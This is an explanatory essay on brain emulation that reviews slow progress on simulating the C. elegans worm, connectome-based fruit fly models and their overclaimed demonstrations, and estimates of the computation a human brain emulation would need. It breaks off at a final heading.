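In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons summarises the sceptics' argument that if there is "still no convincing digital worm", there is little reason to expect a digital version of anything bigger.

In 2011, Jeff Kaufman forecast that emulating a human brain would take hundreds of years, assuming that the worm would take another ten. After reading the comments, he softened this, saying only that he didn't expect anyone to upload a human this century.

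Dalrymple was far more optimistic in the thread under *Whole Brain Emulation*. He expected to finish simulating the worm in two or three years and said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. When pressed for numbers, he gave a 76 per cent chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8 per cent chance by January 2020. A commenter objected that the remaining 0.2 per cent hardly allowed for a global catastrophe, let alone ordinary delays. Dalrymple replied that he put the chance of such a disruption at 0.04 per cent and the chance that the problem was too hard at 0.16 per cent. He admitted that he was probably underestimating how long his own project would take but didn't change the numbers.

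Both of Dalrymple's predictions were wrong, and so was Kaufman's assumption about the next ten years. In 2021 the follow-up post to *Whole Brain Emulation* found no significant progress in either Nemaload or OpenWorm and repeated Kaufman's pessimistic conclusion. In the replies, Dalrymple explained that few people had worked on the problem and that there had been very little money for it. The post was then updated to include this explanation and a list of more recent work.

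One commenter compared modelling the worm to landing a rocket upright. Airliners could land automatically in 1964, but SpaceX didn't land a rocket until 2015, largely because nobody had spent enough on it earlier. Another commenter noted that the DC-X, an experimental rocket with a $60 million budget, had landed upright in 1993. Kaufman replied that he was using the worm to forecast human emulation, which was more like using rocket landings to forecast a self-sustaining colony on Mars.

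The commenter was right that slow progress by a few people is weak evidence of how hard a problem is, but Kaufman was right that a human brain would be much harder. Researchers can see into a living worm because it is thin and transparent, whereas current optical methods can see through at most about 0.75 millimetres of tissue, according to Asterisk. If work on the worm has been slow because its neurons are hard to measure, work on the human brain will be far slower, even if each neuron takes little computation to simulate.

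Some researchers are optimistic again. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years.

### Whether computers were too slow

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s, depending on whether the model has one compartment or five. At those rates, 302 neurons would need between 90 million and 1.2 billion FLOP/s. The upper figure is close to the 1.4 billion estimated earlier from the worm's own neurons and connections. A good graphics card could already do about 10¹² FLOP/s in 2011, when OpenWorm and Nemaload were starting.

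Even at 5,000 times the higher rate, or 20 billion FLOP/s per neuron, the worm would need 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A modern graphics card can do 10¹³ FLOP/s. A neuron as detailed as those in BAAIWorm would probably need less than 20 billion. With 500 compartments, each needing 200 operations per step, and 20,000 steps per second, it would take 2 billion FLOP/s.

Modellers also have to run a model many times to fit its parameters. If they needed 100,000 runs of 100 seconds each, they would have to simulate 10 million seconds in total. If each simulated second takes 1.2 billion FLOP, one card could finish in about 20 minutes. With the figure 5,000 times higher, one card would take 70 days, and 100 cards would take less than a day.

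The conventional simulation that Rosen and colleagues used for comparison took 31 seconds to simulate 0.3 seconds, but most of that time must have gone on overheads, such as starting thousands of tiny steps one after another. Updating 302 simple neurons and about 3,100 connections 15,000 times needs only a few hundred million operations. A processor that does ten billion operations per second could finish them in under a tenth of a second.

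The conclusion would change only if a neuron needed something like Hameroff's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The worm would then need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 30,000 cards. The history of these projects doesn't support such a figure, because nobody wrote down a complete set of equations for the worm's neurons and then found that they took too long to run.

### Other explanations for the delay

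Even if complex neurons take little computation to simulate, they could still have held modellers back by being hard to describe. The worm has some neurons like this, such as RIA, which has separate compartments. But BAAIWorm's neurons are far more detailed than OpenWorm's, and its simulated worm so far has only one main behaviour. Creamer and colleagues predicted responses to stimulation quite well using units simpler than artificial neurons, once they had data to fit the connections. These results suggest that adding detail without measurements doesn't help much, but they don't rule out hidden complexity, especially since BAAIWorm's team had to guess most of its detail.

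The evidence for missing measurements is much stronger. Every group lacked the real values its model needed, and each found a different, sensible way to fill the gap. The Hiroshima team used machine learning, OpenWorm borrowed channels from muscle, BAAIWorm's team fitted the connections to correlations, and Rosen and colleagues counted synapses. Patch clamping can measure the real values, but according to Asterisk a researcher can record from only about three neurons at once. OpenWorm expects to calibrate its new cell types with measurements from about 20 neurons.

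Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) point out in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that neurons with many different properties can produce the same behaviour, so recording more behaviour would not be enough to tell modellers what those properties are. They praise OpenWorm for bringing together what biologists knew, but conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along", because nobody had done experiments designed to supply what a simulation needs.

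Differences between worms make a working model harder to build. Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Modellers usually take the wiring from one group of animals, the gene activity from another and the recordings from a third, so the combined values may not describe any real worm.

Lack of money and coordination helps explain why the measurements are still missing. Dalrymple has said that with $1 million in early funding he wouldn't have had to cancel Nemaload when he did. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and note that no single laboratory has all the skills a full worm model needs. In 2021 Larson called for a dedicated institute to bring these skills together.

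Money alone would not have been enough, though. Henry Markram's Human Brain Project won about €1 billion from the European Union in 2013 and did not meet its goals. Some tools for studying the worm were also not available until recently. Biologists first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, and the sensitive calcium indicators that many laboratories now use date from 2013 to 2015. A well-funded worm project in 2000 would probably have stalled too, but one started in 2015 might have made a lot of progress.

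People have also disagreed about what would count as success. When a commenter asked Dalrymple how his forecast would be judged, he said that his own test was whether the result satisfied him, and that writing an objective one would take months. The 2021 post describes a clear but demanding test that Kaufman proposed. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan and simulate both groups. The simulated worms should respond as their originals had learned to, and also be able to learn new things.

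Kaufman's test can't be run on any current model, because nobody can read an individual worm's connection strengths from a scan. The lack of an agreed test probably didn't slow the work much, but it explains why some people see BAAIWorm as a breakthrough while others think no worm has been uploaded.

### Plans to measure the whole worm

Several researchers now want to collect the missing data systematically. Haspel and colleagues propose to work out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, whether they arrive through synapses, neuropeptides or other routes. They would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, so a flash would activate about two random neurons per worm. A machine would place ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope, stimulate them and record their other neurons. In their tests on a simulated network of 100 neurons, stimulating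 neurons improved predictions much more than recording for longer did.

The paper estimates that researchers would need to run 10-second experiments on about 90,000 worms. That is 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours, of recording (the paper gives 250 days). One set-up could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so the experiments would take just under two years with one set-up and less than a year with two.

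The estimate depends on how complicated worm neurons are, which Haspel and colleagues say nobody knows. There are about 45,000 possible pairs of neurons, so 90,000 worms could cover many of them, but there are 4.5 million possible groups of three. If many neurons respond only to particular combinations of three or more inputs, the experiments will miss most of those combinations, and so will the model unless the modellers can infer them from a general rule. Complex neurons could therefore mean that measuring the worm takes many more experiments, even though simulating it would still take little computing power.

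Haspel and colleagues would count their effort as a success if a single model moved, fed, laid eggs, defecated and mated like a real worm, and responded correctly to new stimuli and to interference with its neurons. A few hundred simulated worms would also have to vary as much as a few hundred real ones. The researchers leave out learning because it takes longer than the few minutes they can easily record.

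In The Transmitter in October 2025, Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding, who both worked on that proposal, added a molecular map to the plan. After recording from a worm, researchers would expand its tissue so that a light microscope could show its wiring and the positions of important molecules. With activity, wiring and molecules from the same animal, they could begin to learn how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour. Boyden and Körding would test the model's predictions, for example by deleting an ion channel in the model and comparing the result with a worm that lacks the gene for it. This is a much harder test than reproducing normal crawling, because a model with the wrong values could crawl well and still respond wrongly to the deletion.

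Michael Skuhersky, another co-author of the 2023 proposal, wants to record the activity of every neuron in thousands of worms and use machine learning to find equations that explain it. He hopes this will reveal the strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Recordings of ordinary activity may not be enough, because Mi and colleagues found that models with the wrong wiring could fit such recordings just as well as models with the right wiring. Stimulating neurons would help to distinguish the right models from the wrong ones.

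In Asterisk, Skuhersky says that a good simulation should behave like a real worm on a real plate, react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and predict the worm's future activity without drifting away from it over time. The last condition may be too strict. Nervous systems are noisy, and the activity of even two identical worms that started in the same state would probably diverge. A fairer test would be whether the model differs from a worm by more than that worm varies between repeats of the same experiment.

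## What the fruit fly shows about simple neuron models

If complicated neurons were the main obstacle to emulating the worm, simple neuron models should fail badly on a larger nervous system. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is a good test because it has well over 100,000 neurons and biologists have mapped their connections. Several groups have used these maps to build simulations in which every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. These simulations get a lot right, although the most widely shared demonstrations are poor evidence of their accuracy.

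### Predicting feeding and grooming

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain. When one neuron fires, the input to each neuron it contacts changes by:

Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV

Here n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and s is +1 if the sender is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The team got the signs from software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images, and they treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. Every neuron has the same threshold, 7 mV above its resting voltage, and the same time constants, which came from earlier research. The team chose only the 0.275 mV, which they set so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts, at about 80 per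 cent of its maximum rate.

The input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so a spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 mV. About 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The team then activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the mouthparts, and 10 of them did. So did four of the other 95 types, which the model had not predicted. The model was therefore right about 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting no movement would have been right about 87 per cent, because only 14 types extended the mouthparts. Finding 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Excluding the 106-type screen, 84 per cent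 did.

Some of the correct predictions were far from obvious. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but, unlike bitter taste, couldn't block the response to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. The model also correctly predicted a difference between two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, but only the group with 103 activated it strongly in the model and in real flies.

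These successes depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random.

The model's errors also suggest what it is missing. It wrongly predicted that an inhibitory neuron called Phantom would not affect feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which can't happen in a model whose neurons are all silent until stimulated. The model also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

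Shiu and colleagues expect the model to capture broad differences between conditions, but not to give accurate firing rates. However, many of their tests involved activating or silencing neurons, and the effects of doing that are harder to predict than ordinary activity.

Neurons that don't spike need a different model. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the brain that detects motion. Almost all the model neurons have a single compartment with a graded voltage. The team took the wiring from the connectome and trained the remaining 734 parameters of each model until it could detect motion in videos. They trained the models without recordings of neurons, but the results agreed with recordings from 26 studies. For example, the models together correctly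 predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to increases or decreases in light.

Both the wiring and the training mattered. With random parameters, the network predicted these preferences well but was poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron responds to. Trained networks with only a coarse version of the wiring predicted neural activity poorly. Success at the task is weaker evidence that the wiring matters. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the real wiring's apparent advantage over random wiring changed substantially when the comparison used the same starting values and a stricter kind of random network.

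### An untuned nervous system in a simulated body

The most thorough test so far is *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026). It used a connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The network has 172,433 neurons, about 570 times as many as the worm, and 35.7 million synapses. Minnick and colleagues kept all of Shiu's parameters and tuned nothing. At ten operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, simulating the neurons takes about 17 billion FLOP/s, under 1 per cent of what a modern graphics card can do.

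Before putting the network in a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, using criteria written in advance. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, have the expected effect, and stop working in a rewired network, where each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but connected to random partners.

| Result | Pathways | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
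| Seven passed | Sugar and bitter taste, two escape pathways, two steering pathways, front-leg grooming | Enough chemical synapses onto the target |
| One worked after the team added a connection | From the giant fibre, which triggers escape, to a motor neuron | Electrical synapses missing from the connectome |
| Two worked only with background activity | DNa01, a steering neuron, from the left side only; DNp09, with the opposite effect to the one expected | No spontaneous activity in the model |
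| One gave no clear answer | Backward walking | The model's leg signals have no direction |
| Four failed | Sugar on the legs, LC4, LC16, LC10a | Too few synapses for leg sugar; LC4 worked with stronger stimulation; LC16 had no effect on the legs; LC10a worked just as well after rewiring |

The giant fibre is the clearest case of missing data. In a real fly, electrical synapses let current flow directly from it into the motor neuron, but the connectome shows only the 13 chemical synapses between them, which make up 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input. When the team added a connection worth 104 synapses on each side, the signal got through. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input.

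Steering shows why background activity matters. The neuron DNa02 turns a walking fly by shortening the strides on one side, but it can't reduce the activity of leg neurons that are already silent. When the team gave every neuron weak random input, DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side, although the effect just missed the preset threshold. The two steering pathways in the table passed without this input because they increased leg activity on the stimulated side. That turns the simulated body the wrong way, so the score of seven slightly overstates how well the model did.

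The team then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics model of a fly's body, using two hand-written rules. One rule turns smells and looming objects into activity in sensory neurons. The other uses the leg motor neurons to set the size of each step. It sets turns by multiplying the difference in smell between left and right by the valence, a number that measures how strongly the brain favours approach over avoidance. The valence comes from the output neurons of the mushroom body, a brain region that flies use to learn about smells.

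Twenty simulated flies, each with different random input, searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour:

| Simulated fly | Average number of sources reached | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 | 11% |
| Random walk | 2.20 | 7% |

The flies also used their senses as they moved. When the team replayed a fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction and ignored its senses, the fly reached only 2 per cent of the sources.

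The gap between 95 and 18 per cent is real, but the interface's hand-written rule already finds the direction of the smell, so the network mainly has to supply a large enough valence. The valence averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with random wiring. When the team fixed the valence at 1.44 in a smaller arena, flies without a working mushroom body reached all three sources, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring carries a strong signal from the nose to the mushroom body's outputs, and that random wiring doesn't. As Minnick and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the network computes the turn.

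The network also responds to smells unrealistically. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. In the model, any odour activated 68 per cent of them, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. A loop of neurons that excited each other caused this. In real flies, much of that excitation passes through electrical synapses, while the model treats every chemical synapse in the loop as a full-strength connection. Weakening one class of these chemical synapses to 15 per cent of its original strength reduced the share of active Kenyon cells to about 6 per cent.

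This rescaling was essential for learning. The team let synapses in the mushroom body weaken whenever a punishment signal arrived. In the original network, flies that received the signal avoided the odour whether or not the two had been paired. After the rescaling, they avoided it only if they had been.

These fixes add a connection, some background input and a scaling factor, none of which makes the model neurons more complicated. This is strong evidence that missing measurements caused many of the failures, but it doesn't show that the fly's dendrites do nothing complicated. Most of the tests checked only whether a strong signal would reach its target, and a neuron with complicated dendrites could pass them too.

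Two other studies show how much a model can do with the wiring and no further measurements. *The cyborg fly* (2026) connected two complete fly connectomes to simulated bodies with engineered actuators, and found that reflexes still worked but coordination needed stand-ins. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) varied properties that nobody has measured. Across 95 settings that let a model of the mushroom body learn, the model retained what it had learned better with the real wiring than with rewired connections in 42 per cent, worse in 7 per cent, and without a clear difference in the rest.

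### The "uploaded" fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Eon's chief executive announced the result as an upload with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Shiu's 2024 paper reports the same percentage, but as the share of its predictions about particular neurons and responses that were correct, not as a measure of how well a simulated fly behaves.

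Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The team, which includes Shiu, combined his brain model with the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues and the NeuroMechFly body. A few neurons in the brain model control the speed and direction of walking and start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the detailed movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and describes the visual system's activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does.

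Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body could make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, because it can already walk and groom. Shiu partly agreed. He told a reporter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model (The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

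Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington reported in *The digital sphinx* that they had connected a simulated fly's body to a simple model of the worm's 302 neurons. They based the model's connection strengths on the number of synapses. They fed 148 signals about the fly's posture and movement into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They trained an artificial network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked realistically.

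The worm's wiring did not need to contain information about walking on six legs. Its motor neurons received a scrambled version of what the legs were doing, and the decoder learned to turn this into the next movement. So lifelike behaviour is not evidence of a faithful brain model if researchers trained an interface to produce it.

Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but a public reviewer of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that they didn't test this. Another reviewer suggested that the trick might work mainly for rhythmic behaviours, since the worm's circuits can also produce rhythms, and that it would be harder to make the worm network navigate by sight. Even if both reviewers are right, realistic walking doesn't show that the simulated brain is realistic.

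The same problem affects most projects that have used models of fly brains to play video games. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus announced the finished connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. Within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, programmers were training it to play Doom and Super Mario 64. In the Doom project, each frame stimulated sensory neurons, the programmer's software converted neural activity into button presses, and damage to the player stimulated two dopamine neurons. In the Super Mario video, Mario kept bumping into walls (Gizmodo (2026)).

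In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examines the demonstrations whose code he could find and concludes that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said that it was overtrained on one song and didn't work on others, so it could succeed without making much use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself, which Mineault thinks makes the connectome "beside the point". *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) also builds the fly's connectome into a trained controller, so the same objection could apply to its ability to walk.

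### Which fly results survive the objection

A result is evidence for a brain model if it depends on the real wiring and researchers did not train the model to produce it.

| Result | Fitted or trained parts | Comparison with altered wiring | Evidence for the brain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding and grooming (Shiu and colleagues) | One number | Yes; sugar response almost always lost | Strong for these circuits |
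| Motion detection (Lappalainen and colleagues) | 734 parameters and a decoder | Yes; coarser wiring predicted activity poorly | Good, because the test was on recordings not used in training |
| 15 pathways (Minnick and colleagues) | None beyond Shiu's number | Yes | Strong for the pathways that passed |
| Finding odours (Minnick and colleagues) | None, but two hand-written rules | Yes; 95% against 18% | Moderate, because the rules compute the turns |
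| Eon's fly (Eon Systems) | Trained movement controllers and hand-set links | None reported | Weak beyond what Shiu's model had already shown |
| Digital sphinx (Brunton and colleagues) | Decoder | Not tested | None |

The strongest results all come from models with very simple neurons. They show that a model can predict something useful about a nervous system without reproducing the internal complexity of its neurons. These models are not emulations, because they cover a small part of what a fly does and mostly leave out hunger, arousal and long-term memory.

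### Why the fly may be easier than the worm

Simple neurons have so far achieved more in the fly than in the worm. There are several plausible reasons, but they are still hypotheses.

Many fly neurons fire spikes, while most worm neurons use graded potentials. If a simulated spiking neuron's voltage is 1 mV too close to its threshold, it still sends nothing unless it crosses the threshold, but a graded neuron can pass the error on. So modellers may need to know the properties of worm neurons more precisely. The fly's visual system is a partial counterexample, because many of its neurons don't spike and a simple model still worked well. But Lappalainen and colleagues had to train hundreds of parameters to make that model work, which suggests that modelling graded neurons requires better measurements rather than more complicated equations.

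The fly also has more neurons that do similar jobs. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and the model gets each one wrong by 50 per cent in a random direction, their average is wrong by only about 5 per cent. The worm usually has just one left-right pair of each type, and cells such as RIA do several jobs at once. When Minnick and colleagues disabled a random 20 per cent of the fly's neurons, it still reached an average of 2.5 out of three odour sources. But disabling the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses nearly silenced the leg neurons, and the fly reached no sources.

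Errors might also spread less in the fly than in the worm. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* found that modelled activity in the fly's brain splits into small circuits that hardly affect one another. However, an earlier analysis of the worm found similar circuits, so the two animals may not differ in this way.

The fly models may have done better partly because their tests were easier. Biologists know what many individual types of fly neuron do, so modellers can stimulate the right cells and check the right outputs. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming partly because other researchers had already studied them well, and most of their predictions were about whether a neuron would respond or a behaviour would occur. Randi and colleagues' test in the worm was much harder, because it covered thousands of pairs of neurons, most of which nobody had chosen for a known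 function. A fly model might do badly on that test, while a worm model tested only on familiar reflexes might do well. Until researchers test models of both animals in the same way, the fly's better results can't show that worm neurons are harder to model.

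## What neuron complexity does to estimates of the brain's computing cost

Simulating a worm or a fly takes little computing power, even with high estimates of the computation each neuron needs. These estimates matter much more for the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Every extra million FLOP/s per neuron adds nearly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to the total, the capacity of more than 8,000 graphics cards.

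### Performance, imitation and physics

An estimate of the brain's "computing power" may refer to the computation a machine needs to perform the same tasks as a brain by any method, to reproduce how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, or to simulate the physics and chemistry inside the cells.

These computing requirements can differ greatly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do the supercomputer's work.

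A more complicated neuron takes more computation to simulate physically, and usually more to imitate. But it makes the brain's performance on tasks harder to match only if that performance depends on the complication and a computer can't get the same result with less computation.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Its main estimate starts with a multiplication that many earlier writers had also used:

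FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

By most counts, the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. The spike rate is less certain. Some older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, which a busy neuron can reach, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all its neurons to sustain that rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings often give higher rates, partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

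A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the simplest model adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOP. This allows for how a synapse's current rises and fades, which another researcher had estimated at 40 FLOP, and for details that nobody has included yet.

- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
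- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

This sum counts a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update might take several FLOP. Updating on a clock instead of on spikes therefore raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more, even with the same assumptions about biology.

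The program also has to work out when each neuron fires, which takes about as much computing as simulating the synapses. There are at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but most neuron models need an update every millisecond or more often, while a typical synapse receives at most one spike a second. A very simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds, would need about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Izhikevich model, a point neuron that can reproduce many firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels in a single compartment, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

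Learning adds to the computation needed to emulate a brain, but nobody knows by how much because nobody knows the brain's learning rule. Training an artificial network by backpropagation takes roughly twice as much computation per step as running it. Models that give each synapse several interacting memories might need 2 to 30 times as much computation as models with one number per synapse. Carlsmith also notes that ordinary signalling uses more than half of the energy in the neocortex, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If energy use is proportional to computation, which is far from certain, learning should no more than double the computation needed. That amount would rise much further if learning depended on quantities at each synapse that change quickly between spikes, because the program could no longer ignore silent synapses.

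Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's task performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. These are judgements about what would be enough, and a more efficient method might need less. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

One way to check these numbers is to ignore neurons and estimate how much computing it takes to do the same job. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the brain. Hidden complexity inside neurons doesn't affect such an estimate if the program really does everything the retina does. It is doubtful that Moravec's did, since some networks that later researchers trained to predict the retina's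 output lead to much higher estimates. Carlsmith gives Moravec's kind of estimate less weight than the one based on counting spikes, and gives those from the retinal networks even less.

### How much dendrites add

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that the shape of a neuron limits how much computation its dendrites can add. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and an S-shaped function takes 10, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOP per update. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own S-shaped function, raises this to 1,120. Dendrites branch like a tree and each input joins at one place, so there can't be more of these functions than inputs. The neuron therefore needs at most about 11 times as many FLOP as the point neuron.

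This comparison assumes the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every update. But if each synapse receives one spike a second, only one spike arrives per millisecond on average. A program that adds inputs only when spikes arrive then needs 1 FLOP per millisecond for the addition and 10 for the cell body's function. Giving the neuron 100 branches and recomputing all of them every millisecond adds about 1,100 FLOP, so the neuron takes roughly 100 times as much computation as it would without them.

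Dendrites can therefore raise a low estimate a lot. But simulating the neuron with 100 branches still takes only 1.1 million FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is the top of Carlsmith's range.

A program could avoid much of this computation by updating a branch only when a spike reaches it. In this example, each branch has ten synapses and receives ten spikes a second, so it would need 10 updates a second instead of 1,000. The saving shrinks as neurons get more inputs. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets a new spike every tenth of a millisecond, so updating the whole cell at each spike takes about as much work as updating it at short, fixed intervals. A program may also have to track the voltage throughout an NMDA spike.

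### Levels of detail

An emulation has to reproduce a brain's internal dynamics, so its cost depends on how much of the cell's interior matters. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail in a 2008 roadmap called *Whole Brain Emulation*, the same title as Kaufman's later post about the worm. Five of them show how fast the cost climbs:

| Level of detail | Main assumptions | FLOP/s |
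|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections, 1 FLOP, 100 steps per second | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP, 1,000 steps per second | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical compartments | 10¹⁵ compartments, 1,000 FLOP, 10⁴ steps per second | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ concentrations, 1,000 FLOP, 10⁴ steps per second | 10²⁵ |
| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ molecules, 1,000 FLOP, 10¹⁵ steps per second | 10⁴³ |

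Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't quite follow from its assumptions. The total is 10¹⁹ if every connection needs 10 FLOP at every step, and 10¹⁵ if only the neurons do.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most attendees expected an emulation to need a level of detail between spiking neurons and concentrations of small molecules, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The group was small and had a special interest in emulation, and it voted before most of the experiments on dendrites, worms and flies described above. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can leave out.

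The computing power needed can also vary widely within one level of detail. The estimate of 10²² FLOP/s for electrical compartments assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron with five compartments takes 4 million FLOP/s. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 30,000 times less.

The roadmap's appendix gives another estimate, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, for neurons with 10,000 compartments each. This seems to be a mistake, because it allows 1,200 FLOP per second for each compartment, whereas the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1,200 per millisecond. The corrected total is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

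### Counting molecules

The highest estimates treat molecules as the brain's processors. Hameroff's count of tubulins is one example. Another comes from *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), by the philosopher Paul Thagard. He starts from the billion or so proteins in a typical cell, and supposes that every protein in the brain's neurons is a small processor and that hormones let each neuron influence a million others. This gives him 10²³ calculations per second.

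The paper first multiplies a billion proteins by 100 billion neurons and gets 10¹⁷. The correct product is 10²⁰, so the total should be 10²⁶. Multiplying proteins by the neurons they might affect also gives only a number of possible influences, and converting that to calculations per second requires an assumption about how often each one happens. Thagard's examples suggest that many happen slowly. He notes that neuropeptides can act for hours or days, and that slow synapses work over seconds.

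Thagard argues convincingly that chemistry affects thinking, since drugs and hormones change mood, which changes decisions. But he also says that models of the mind don't need to include molecular detail. A few slowly changing numbers for hormone levels could capture much of what he describes and would add almost no computation.

Reviewers sometimes report different figures for the same estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom list Thagard's estimate as 10²³ and another author's, based on microtubules, as 10²⁸, while Carlsmith lists both as 10²¹.

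### From one neuron to 86 billion

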